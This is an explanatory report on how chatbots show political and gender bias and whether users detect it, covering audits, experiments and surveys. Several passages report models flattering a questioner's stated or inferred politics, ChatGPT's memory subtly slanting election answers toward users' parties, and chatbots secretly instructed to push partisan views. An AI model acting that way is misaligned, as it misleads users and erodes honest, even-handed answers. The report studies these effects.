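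The hostile media effect can explain why Republicans see more slant than Democrats, but not why Democrats see slant in the same direction. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Republicans give a model an average score of −0.4 and Democrats give it −0.1, where negative scores mean it leans left. If the effect moves the two parties equally far in opposite directions, the score without it would be −0.25. If it affects only Republicans, the score would be −0.1. The model remains on the left in both cases, because any effect on Democrats would make them rate an answer as further right than it is.

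Republicans and Democrats who have read about "woke AI" may both expect a chatbot's answers to lean left, and the effect of that shared expectation is harder to rule out. It would not explain why readers saw so much more slant in OpenAI's answers than in Google's, since they did not know which company's model had written which answer. But it could move every model's score to the left, including those that look neutral. Researchers could test for this by adding answers written by a bipartisan panel and telling readers that a chatbot wrote them.

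### From a perceived slant to a biased answer

Even when readers correctly identify which way an answer leans, there may be a good reason for it. One answer, though, was one-sided by any reasonable standard because it left out the other side's main arguments. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and readers saw its answer as left-leaning. Anyone can check that the answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

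Users' perceptions of slant are a weaker guide to actual bias when the dispute is partly about facts. Hall told Harrison that an answer users think is neutral may not be correct, and that a correct answer may not look neutral. For example, users could rate an answer as slanted because it reports strong evidence against a party's policy, even if the answer isn't biased. Neutrality can also favour the status quo, because giving both sides equal room makes change look optional.

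A chatbot can also be neutral when it should not be. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that each person should decide. Google quickly fixed the problem. Hall argues that a good chatbot has to distinguish questions that depend on values from those where the evidence is overwhelming.

### Asking the models for their opinions

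Researchers can also give a model a political questionnaire instead of relying on readers' impressions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models posed as American voters and answered 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 real voters. Every model came out on the Democratic side. Grok's models were the most conservative on average, whereas Hall's readers placed Grok furthest left.

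Both results can be true. A model could pick moderate options in a questionnaire and still write one-sided explanations and arguments, which are what readers see. The studies also used different versions of Grok, and telling a model to imitate a voter may change its choices. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, warn that simulated personas and ready-made political categories can distort results and miss how models behave in general use.

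In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the Political Compass, a popular online test, and two sets of questions from Pew Research Center. All six models leaned left on all three. The researchers then repeated many of the questions, adding one sentence beforehand in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

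The table covers the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. It shows how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers, with the range across the six models.

| Who seemed to be asking | Closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A one-sentence conservative introduction moved every model from the Democratic side to the Republican one. It had about eight times the effect of the progressive introduction on the researchers' main measure, partly because the answers were already close to the Democratic end and had little room to move further.

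Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason, which is that the models may have been adapting to an imagined left-leaning professor. When asked what answer the questioner wanted to hear, with nobody's politics stated, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time. When asked to describe the questioner, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what causes it, but the models' answers also barely changed when the questioner was introduced as a university researcher, which fits this explanation.

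This makes it less surprising that users disagree. A conservative who mentions her politics and a student who doesn't could truthfully report opposite slants in the same chatbot.

### How a newspaper's test changed with its instructions

The Washington Post counted how often six newer models gave only one side's arguments, rather than using multiple-choice questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70%. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50%, and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

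The newspaper had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, repeats the test with two of the models and gets similar results. It then removes the restrictions one after another. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
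|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's test | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No special instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No special instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A question was excluded as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One excluded question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. In the newspaper's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, which helped it look balanced. Most Republicans would probably not have minded that the other models left that argument out.

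Another experiment in the critique suggests that even the instruction not to give "the essay" a title affected the results, perhaps because an essay usually argues for one side, though the effect was within the margin of error. But the experiments as a whole show that a newspaper or company can get very different figures from the same model by making choices unrelated to politics.

The critique still leaves evidence of slant in ChatGPT's answers. Under the fairest conditions, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least a slight preference for the left, although only 21% failed to give the right's arguments real consideration. For Claude, 30% showed a preference and none ignored the right's case. A chatbot that always presents both sides would pass the newspaper's test, but a reader could fairly call it slanted if it always favored the same side.

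### Companies marking their own work

In 2025 President Trump ordered that chatbots from companies doing business with the American government be free of political bias, which gave AI companies a reason to publish results showing little political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order's definition of bias tends to favour the government's own position on disputed issues such as diversity programmes.

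OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published that October, describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. OpenAI used its own model, GPT-5 thinking, to look for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's anger or slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
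- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Each answer was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 meant very biased. OpenAI's older models scored at most 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones. They stayed close to OpenAI's standard on neutral questions and did worse on angry ones. Angry liberal questions caused more bias than angry conservative ones.

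Different measures may explain why OpenAI's result seems to contradict Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models adapted far more to conservatives. OpenAI measured distance from objectivity, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured movement from a starting point on the left. If a model starts slightly left, a conservative question may first move it closer to the middle, while a liberal one moves it further away.

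OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so the total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were political, almost 1% of the political ones could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. The test also left out answers that draw on web searches, which people may well use for news.

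A month later Anthropic, which makes Claude, released a test built on pairs of requests, one approaching an issue from the left and the other from the right. A good model treats both "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). On this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic published the test so that others could repeat it, and now runs similar evaluations before each model launch.

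Grok therefore did well here at about the time Hall's readers placed it furthest left. The tests measure different things. A chatbot can argue either side equally well when asked to and still favour one side when a user asks an open question.

Claude was also the judge in Anthropic's main test. The company checked Claude's verdicts by having GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts, and the two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a reply that called the issue complex without doing what the user asked. Claude gave pairs with such replies lower scores. The same vagueness could help a model that has been told to sound neutral.

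In an essay, Hall objects to companies grading their own products and adds that AI judges often disagree with ordinary Americans about slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19% of "Far Left" content but only 2% of "Far Right" content. An AI judge that made these errors would exaggerate left-leaning slant and miss extreme right-leaning slant.

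Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit that instead used human experts to judge 12,542 answers about the news from four popular chatbots. They found 90% of answers about elections materially flawed, but the flaw could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. More than half must therefore have failed only on bias or sources, and the combined figure does not show how many of those were biased.

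### When the answer depends on the user

ChatGPT can use earlier conversations to tailor later replies, but all these tests rest on the assumption that a chatbot gives everyone roughly the same answer. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton University examined how this tailoring affects political answers in people's own accounts.

The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives the preliminary results. Between 31 October and 3 November, researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races: Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. Participants first told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their accounts. In one, a voter concerned mainly about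 living costs asked whom to support in the Texas Senate race.

The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repetition matters because ChatGPT's answers to the same question can differ by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers were personalised.

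Answers with memory on differed from answers with memory off more than two memory-off answers differed from each other. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers with memory on moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This shift is small, roughly equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by one point, and far smaller than the shifts in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, where the person asking declared a political identity and the model had to pick an option.

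The real effect of personalisation could be larger than the measured one, because ChatGPT can often still see a user's name and general location with memory off, so the comparison was not with a completely anonymous user. If the judges tended to see everything as left-leaning, that would affect both kinds of answer and largely cancel out when the two were compared.

Users would find this slant very hard to notice. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. A Democrat in Ohio would see a reasonable summary that gave slightly more space to points she already cared about. She would have to compare her answer with a Republican neighbour's to discover the slant.

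*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns that users can be unaware that a model has inferred things about them and adjusted its answers. This personalisation also makes surveys of perceived slant less reliable. If each person's chatbot leans slightly towards that person's views, Democrats and Republicans could both honestly report that it seems fair, although neither has seen the other's version. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had all their readers judge the same set of answers, which made the slant comparable but left out the effect of personalisation.

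### Other countries and everyday opinion

The political centre varies between countries. According to the critique of the Washington Post's test, conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept public healthcare systems that many Americans consider left-wing. A Canadian reader might see no slant in an answer that an American reader places on the left.

Researchers in Denmark had several models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, take positions on statements from the quizzes that match Danish voters with candidates (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). They placed the answers on one scale for economic policy and another for personal freedom and authority. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. The study does not show whether Danish voters notice the models' positions.

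Machine translation can disadvantage some politicians by translating them poorly, even if it doesn't shift their words to the left or right. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 study of European Parliament speeches by Lerner and Yvon. Language models translated speakers from the traditional left and right better than those from the radical left and far right, and also translated the Greens poorly. Someone who reads only the translation might blame the politician for clumsy wording that the translation introduced.

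The large surveys on AI cover bias in general, so it is harder to tell how many people believe that chatbots favour a party. The Princeton researchers report that even estimates of how many American adults use AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. Interviews suggest that some users see chatbots as a way to avoid slant. Columbia Journalism Review reports on a study in which all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought it was less biased.

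Twenty people are too few to represent a country, but their view is compatible with the 2025 study. An American could see every chatbot as left-leaning and still think each one is fairer than the newspapers.

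## Can people spot bias in the output in front of them?

A single answer can't show that a chatbot or translator tends to portray doctors as men, but researchers can calculate how many answers would. Researchers have given people deliberately biased chatbots and asked afterwards whether they noticed anything. About half did in one experiment, and nobody did in another.

### How many stories it takes

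Suppose Ana, the hypothetical surgeon in Lisbon, asks a chatbot for a story about a doctor and gets one about a man. An even-handed chatbot would write about a man half the time. One with the skew that Talukdar and Salmani found in GPT-3.5's stories would do so 67.5% of the time. If Ana initially thought the two kinds of chatbot were equally likely, this story should raise her confidence that hers is skewed from 50% to only 57%, since 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.5) = 0.57.

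Ana can learn more by asking for many stories and counting. To work out how many she needs, she has to choose two numbers. One is the risk of wrongly accusing an even-handed chatbot, usually set at 5% (the significance level). The other is the chance of catching a skewed one, usually set at 80% (the power). If p is the share of men in the skewed chatbot's stories, the number of stories is roughly:

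n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For doctors, p is 0.675, the top line is about 1.89 and the bottom line is 0.0306, so Ana needs about 62 stories. For nurses, 90% of whom were women, she needs about ten. If a chatbot made 55% of its doctors men, she would need about 780.

The formula gives slightly optimistic results because it replaces whole-number counts with a smooth curve. An exact test adds up the probability of every possible count instead.

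| | Doctors (67.5% men) | Nurses (90% women) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories according to the formula | 62 | 10 |
| Count of one gender that would show a skew | 40 or more | 9 or more |
| Chance of reaching that count | 74% | 74% |
| Fewest stories that give at least an 80% chance | 65 | 12 |

By this standard, Talukdar and Salmani's own audit was small. The doctor was a man in 27 of their 40 stories about doctors, which only just passes the exact test. If the true share of men is 67.5%, an audit of that size would detect the skew only 57% of the time.

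Ana would also have to start a new chat for each story, because the calculation assumes the stories are independent and a chatbot's earlier answers in a conversation can affect its later ones. Few people outside research would open 65 chats to ask for the same story.

### What the chatbot would have told someone else

Collecting more answers doesn't help a user spot bias in how a chatbot treats different people. Ana could ask for career advice 100 times and never learn what the chatbot would have told a man.

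OpenAI looked for differences of this kind in its own models. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) explain in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that ChatGPT can store a user's name and at the time had access to it in about 15% of chats. They took the opening messages of real conversations, mostly from paying subscribers, and had six models answer them as if the users had different names. They then used another language model to compare the answers in pairs and check whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

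Two answers can differ by chance, even when the name has no effect. One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get the childcare projects and the man the engineering ones, which looks sexist. In another quarter it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore used a net rate:

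net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit its reverse

In this example, the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0. The real models' net rate for gender was below 0.1% across a random sample of English messages. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences between men and women in the accuracy or clarity of the answers.

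A rate of 0.1% means one extra stereotyped pair of answers in every 1,000. A couple who asked ChatGPT the same questions and compared the answers every evening for a year would probably find nothing, and if they did find a pair that looked sexist, they couldn't rule out chance. Eloundou and colleagues similarly argue that bias can reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users even if no single user can detect it.

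The average is low partly because most requests, such as dividing 44 by 4, leave little room for a stereotype. The study also covered only names and opening messages, so it would have missed a chatbot adapting to a user's writing style or interests. OpenAI evaluated its own chatbot, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same private chats. But people who rated public examples largely agreed with the AI judge about gender, though less about race.

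### When the cue is a voice

Most users can hide or change their name more easily than their voice. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that process speech directly instead of first turning it into text. The test used 1,370 recordings in which men and women with similar accents and ages said the same everyday things. After each recording, a model had to choose which of two terms described the speaker, for example "logical" or "emotional", or "lawyer" or "legal assistant".

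Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias of the eight models, three of which had no significant bias. Its odds of choosing the job associated with men were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. If the skew were equal for both sexes, the model would pick the stereotyped job about 58% of the time. By the formula above, a listener would need about 320 answers to tell that from an even split.

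The models that were good at recognising a speaker's gender also tended to stereotype. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the gender of 99% of speakers correctly, while Llama-Omni, which had no significant bias, got 36% right. Voice had a stronger effect than a name: when Gemini received the same words as text with a typically male or female name attached, the odds ratio for jobs fell from about 1.9 to 1.3.

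These were forced choices about recordings, and people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "lawyer" and "legal assistant". The researchers also had models write short profiles of a man and a woman who had said the same thing. Gemini more often called the men "analytical" and "authoritative" and the women "engaging" and "collaborative". A woman described as engaging would have no reason to suspect that a man was more likely to be called analytical.

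Holtermann and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 Americans, half of them aged 60 or over. They asked whether people would still use a voice chatbot if they learned that it inferred things such as their gender or ethnicity and used them to shape its replies. Of the respondents, 43.6% said they would avoid it. The paper reports that 32.7% would use it anyway, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all respondents or only of daily chatbot users. Strong reluctance was much more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43%) than among daily users (8%), and women were more reluctant than men.

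The survey measured how people react to being told about the practice, not whether they can detect a stereotype by listening to a chatbot's replies. The question also combined privacy with unequal treatment, so a person could object to having their gender inferred even if the replies were fair. Still, many people would apparently refuse to use a tool because of something they would be very unlikely to notice themselves.

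### Missing a pattern in plain sight

People may not see a pattern even when they are shown many examples of it. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Sundar and Jang (2025) ran three online experiments with 769 people, using a prototype program that detects emotions from faces. They showed participants photographs representing the program's training data and asked whether it treated every racial group equally.

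In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black, so a program could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In the second, participants could see only white faces in both groups, so the program would have no examples of people of other races. The third compared both kinds of imbalance with their opposites, such as happy Black and sad white faces, and with a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

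Most participants noticed no bias in any of the three experiments, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They mainly began to notice it when the program read white people's expressions correctly but got Black people's wrong. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to perceive bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

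Unequal performance is a stronger cue because it requires less reasoning. A person only has to see a smiling Black man labelled as sad to find fault with the program's performance. To find fault with the training photographs, they have to notice that race and emotion are correlated in them and know that a program can learn the correlation. Chen adds that once people see biased performance, they judge by that and ignore the training data.

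The experiments tested what participants knew about AI as well as what they noticed, so participants may have noticed more than the results suggest. Someone could see that all the sad faces were Black and still say that the program treated everyone equally, because they didn't know how it learned.

Chatbot users never see the training data, so the result about performance matters more to them. It should also apply to text tasks with a right answer, such as translating "my husband is a kindergarten teacher", where a feminine noun for the teacher is wrong. It is less relevant to stories, because making a doctor male is not an error. Patterns may also be harder to see in text than in photographs. A viewer can see the race of a dozen faces at a glance, but a reader of a dozen stories has to remember who was in each one.

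### Hits and false alarms

A proper test of whether people can spot bias includes both biased and unbiased output. If all the output were biased, a person who calls everything biased would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore need the false-alarm rate, the share of people who report bias in unbiased output, as well as the hit rate, or sensitivity, which is the share who report bias in biased output.

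*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides enough data to work out both. The researchers recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to discuss unfamiliar political topics with a chatbot and get its advice on dividing a city's budget. One topic was covenant marriage, which has stricter rules on divorce. The researchers had secretly told some chatbots to answer as a "radical right US Republican" or a "radical left US Democrat", without using words that would give this away. They told other chatbots to be neutral. At the end, they asked everyone whether the models had been "biased in any way".

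The paper gives the number of hits. The number of false alarms follows from its totals of correct and incorrect judgements.

| | Said it was biased | Said it was not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased chatbot | 101 (54%) | 87 (46%) | 188 |
| Neutral chatbot | 17 (15%) | 94 (85%) | 111 |

People called biased chatbots biased more than three times as often as they called neutral ones biased, so they were clearly not guessing. But their "not biased" verdicts were unreliable, since 87 of the 181 people who gave one had been using a chatbot with radical instructions. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to recognize a biased chatbot.

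The chatbots' instructions were more extreme than anything a large company would likely use, which should have made the bias easier to spot. The obscure topics made it harder, since people who have never heard of covenant marriage don't know which arguments are missing. The test was also lenient, because people who said a chatbot was biased didn't have to name the direction of the bias. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since even the neutral chatbot moved people's opinions to the left on the topics that liberals usually support.

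The earlier calculation about the Calgary students, 41% of whom said they had experienced bias, used invented rates. With these rates instead, a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 85%, the true share who had experienced bias would be about 67%. This is only an illustration, because the Americans judged a conversation they had just had, while the students recalled every AI system they had ever used.

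In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested gender bias and got a very different result. They asked university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, using a short biography. Of the 83 students who had an AI assistant, 42 had one instructed to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. When this assistant wrote plans by itself, 63% of its sentences about men described them as independent or driven, compared with 29% of those about women. The neutral assistant's figures were 61% and 59%.

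Afterwards, none of the 42 students with the biased assistant said they had noticed anything unusual, and neither did any of the 41 with the neutral one. With a group this small, the true share of students who would report noticing the bias could still be as high as about 7%.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the difference. Asking whether a chatbot was "biased in any way" prompts people to consider bias, while asking whether they noticed anything "unusual" does not. A stereotype is also, almost by definition, not unusual. Each student read about only one graduate, so a student whose assistant suggested nursing for a woman never saw what it would have suggested for a man with the same record.

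Larger experiments also suggest that many people miss bias while they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports on 2,582 people whose assistants offered one-sided suggestions, and most were unaware of the bias.

Comparable tests of translations are hard to find, although they would be easier to score. Researchers could show bilingual readers Hungarian sentences with English translations, some of which add a gender that the original doesn't state. Objecting to "he is a doctor" would count as a hit if the original was neutral and as a false alarm if it said the doctor was a man.

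### Comparing answers fairly

Showing people the answer for a woman next to the answer for a man could help them notice bias. Users can make this comparison themselves by changing a name or pronoun and asking again in a new chat. Vague requests are the best ones to try. Participants in Gaba and colleagues' study generally thought bias was more apparent when a prompt was vague or concerned gender or race, and one said that vagueness makes the model rely on assumptions.

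However, comparing answers can also produce false alarms. When Eloundou and colleagues first told their AI judge which group had received which answer, it classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often did the same when they swapped the group labels, although the same difference can't fit a stereotype in both directions. They solved this by hiding the labels and having the judge determine which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

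People could use the same method. Ana could ask a friend to collect ten pairs of answers, remove the names and shuffle them. If she can pick out the woman's answer in nine or ten pairs, the chatbot is very probably treating the names differently. If she gets five right, any sexism she saw when the names were visible may have come from her own expectations. She would still have to decide whether a difference is unfair, and people may disagree about that. One participant in Gaba and colleagues' study said that what is "unfair to me may be fair to you."

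### Pooling what users see

Users can also combine their experiences. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), by Shen and colleagues, uses that term for ordinary users detecting and investigating harmful behaviour in the systems they use. It argues that users can find problems organised audits miss, even if they know nothing about how the system works. A later paper, *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), says users have done this with search engines, online rating systems and machine translators.

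There are good reasons to expect users to notice bias before researchers do. They try languages and situations that a small research team wouldn't think of, and together they see far more output. A Tagalog-speaking midwife may come across a mistranslation that no auditor had listed. But researchers sometimes find a bias first. Prates and colleagues had counted Google Translate's pronouns three years before complaints about them went viral in 2021.

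Pooling results also deals with both problems a lone user faces. If 65 people each ask for one story about a doctor, together they have enough stories to detect the skew in the first example, without anyone opening 65 chats. If they use their own accounts, they can also compare what the chatbot tells different people.

Pooling results from many users only works if people share every result. Suppose an even-handed chatbot writes a story about a doctor for each of 1,000 users, and the only people who post theirs are 65 users annoyed that their doctor was a man. Every posted story would have a male doctor. To measure the bias, a group should agree on a prompt in advance, and everyone should report what they get, including the dull answers.

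### Warnings and coaching

A general notice that AI wrote something doesn't seem to make people more critical of stereotypes. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate statements about men and women from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half the statements were stereotypes from Google's autocomplete suggestions, such as "Men suppress their feelings". The other half were established facts written by people, for example that women tend to hold fewer positions of power.

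Without a notice, the typical rating was 3 for the stereotypes and 4 for the facts. When the researchers told people that AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones, the rating for the stereotypes stayed at 3. People did take about 0.3 seconds longer over the facts. The notice didn't mention bias, so a more specific one might work better. The ratings also measured agreement, and a person can recognise a stereotype and still believe it.

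A more active approach is to warn people about bias while they write a prompt. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, built an image generator that did this and tested it on 344 people. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) gives the example of someone who asked for beautiful girls in a forest. The tool explained that the wording reinforces the idea that female beauty is mainly physical, and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead. One group got this kind of coaching, a second got coaching on how to write more detailed prompts, and a third got none.

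People who received the coaching on inclusiveness said they were more aware of bias than those who received none. They also felt more able to write effective prompts than people in either of the other groups. But both kinds of coaching made the tool more frustrating to use, so some of the annoyance probably came from the interruption itself. Some participants resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist", or complained that the tool warned them about bias and then produced biased images anyway.

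The gain in reported awareness is unsurprising, because the tool had just told people that AI can be biased. The experiment didn't test whether they could then tell a biased image from a fair one. It also concerned only images, and the warnings were often about the user's wording. Someone who asks for a story about a doctor has written nothing that needs correcting, so a tool would have to warn her about bias in its own output instead.

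Warnings can also be false alarms. One participant asked for "a cute toad" and received a warning about bias and a suggestion for better wording. Sundar, who worked on both this study and the one with faces, suggests letting users turn the coaching off. That would spare them false alarms but also let them avoid warnings they need.

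## Do people who know about bias trust these tools less?

People who know about bias probably trust these tools a little less, but it depends on what they know. In an American experiment, people who read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party found it less persuasive, while those who read a general notice about bias changed their minds as much as those who read no notice. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which can show that awareness and distrust occur in the same people but not that one causes the other.

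### Awareness and worry in Indonesia

*What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* reports that 38.8% of respondents who had heard of bias were concerned about AI (254 of 654), compared with 26.1% of those who had not (41 of 157).

The difference is 12.7 percentage points. If the respondents had been a random sample, its margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.388 × 0.612 / 654 + 0.261 × 0.739 / 157) ≈ 0.078

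The true difference would then probably lie between about 5 and 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the sample wasn't random, and the 654 included people who said they knew little about bias, so the comparison is between those who chose the lowest answer and everyone else. People who chose the lowest answer may simply be less interested in technology and so have less to worry about.

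The concern was also mild. The question asked about developing tools for the respondent's own regional language, and the most worried answer was "a little worried". Of all 861 respondents, 313 chose an answer with that phrase, and 287 of those also said they were enthusiastic. A teacher who looks forward to a Javanese translator but has some doubts about it would count as concerned, though she hardly distrusts the technology.

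The researchers suggest that awareness of bias affects concern less than awareness of privacy problems does. Of the people who thought AI fails to protect personal data, 45% were concerned, compared with 27% of those who thought it protects data adequately. But respondents judged AI itself on privacy, whereas on bias they only reported what they had heard. Someone who has heard of bias may still think it rare. Asking whether AI treats people fairly might have produced just as large a difference.

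Another analysis in the same paper used a stricter definition of awareness, which classed 448 people as aware of bias and 363 as unaware. The aware group rated six kinds of language tool 1.4% more important than respondents as a whole did, and the unaware group rated them 1.7% less important. The exception was machine translation, which the aware group rated slightly less important. These differences are tiny, and people can consider a tool important without trusting it. Still, there is no sign here that people who know about bias want to do without the tools.

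### The 57-point gap

Talukdar and Salmani describe an "awareness–trust gap" of 57.2 percentage points as the central finding of their survey in Calgary. To calculate it, they averaged the students' agreement with three statements about bias, which was 89%, 86% and 55%, and got 76.7%. They then averaged agreement with four statements about trust and got 19.5%:

- trusting AI to make ethical decisions (19%)
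- being comfortable with AI in hiring (16%)
- finding it acceptable for AI to grade video interviews (10%)
- believing that the people and organisations behind AI will follow frameworks for equity, diversity and inclusion (32%)

Subtracting one average from the other doesn't show whether the students who knew about bias were the ones who lacked trust. The table shows three ways that, in a group of 100 people, the 77 who know about bias could overlap with the 20 who trust AI.

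| | Everyone who trusts AI knows about bias | Knowledge and trust are unrelated | Nobody who trusts AI knows about bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know about bias and trust AI | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Know about bias but don't trust AI | 57 | 62 | 77 |
| Don't know about bias but trust AI | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Neither know about bias nor trust AI | 23 | 18 | 3 |
| Trust among those who know | 26% | 19% | 0% |
| Trust among those who don't know | 0% | 22% | 87% |
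| Gap | 57 points | 57 points | 57 points |

People who know about bias trust these tools more than other people do in the left-hand column and far less in the right-hand column, but the gap is always 57 points.

Talukdar and Salmani could look for a link by comparing each student's answers about bias and trust, but this would reveal little because only 11 students did not agree that AI can be biased. If 19% of a group that small trusted AI with ethical decisions, the margin of error would be 23 percentage points. The results for men and women weakly suggest a link. Women were more often concerned about minorities in training data and less often trusted AI with ethical decisions (14%, against 21% of men). But if two more of the 28 women had trusted it, the difference in trust would have disappeared.

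The size of the gap between awareness and trust also depends on which statements are compared. The lowest awareness figure is 23 points above the highest trust figure, while the highest awareness figure is 79 points above the lowest trust figure.

Talukdar and Salmani asked whether there is a paradox between students' awareness of AI bias and their trust in AI. High awareness with low trust is not a paradox, and they acknowledge that it may reflect critical thinking. A student who believes that AI can discriminate has a good reason not to want it to make hiring decisions. It would be stranger if students knew about bias and were still happy for AI to make such decisions. The gap between awareness and trust would then be close to zero, so a smaller gap is not necessarily better.

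None of the trust statements covers translating an email or asking a chatbot a question, which is how most people meet the tools.

### Perceived bias among people who use chatbots

Amat-Lefort and colleagues measured both perceived bias and trust among 1,343 people who use chatbots for emotional support. They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly each opinion predicts another with the others held constant. The table shows the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

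| Opinion of the chatbot | Link with trust | Link with perceived benefits |
|---|---|---|
| It protects privacy | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| It adapts to the user | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| It seems humanlike | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| It is biased | −0.11 | −0.30 |

Among users with the same opinion of a chatbot's privacy, adaptability and humanlike manner, the model predicts that a user who sees one standard deviation more bias in it will trust it 0.11 standard deviations less. Of the four factors, perceived bias has the weakest link with trust, less than a quarter as strong as that of privacy.

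However, the coefficient of −0.11 doesn't mean that people who find a chatbot biased trust it almost as much as everyone else does. It measures only the link between perceived bias and trust that remains after the model accounts for opinions about privacy and the other factors. Perceived bias and trust scored 0.72 on a measure of overlap where 1 would mean that the two scales were indistinguishable, and perceived bias overlapped almost as much with opinions about privacy. Some of the overlap may also come from people's tendency to agree with every statement.

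People who saw more bias also used chatbots less for emotional support, and the model divides this link into two parts:

- through trust: −0.111 × 0.348 = −0.039
- through perceived benefits: −0.297 × 0.476 = −0.141

Benefits therefore account for nearly four-fifths of the link. Someone who feels that a chatbot misunderstands her religion may stop confiding in it mainly because its advice doesn't help her, whether or not she trusts it.

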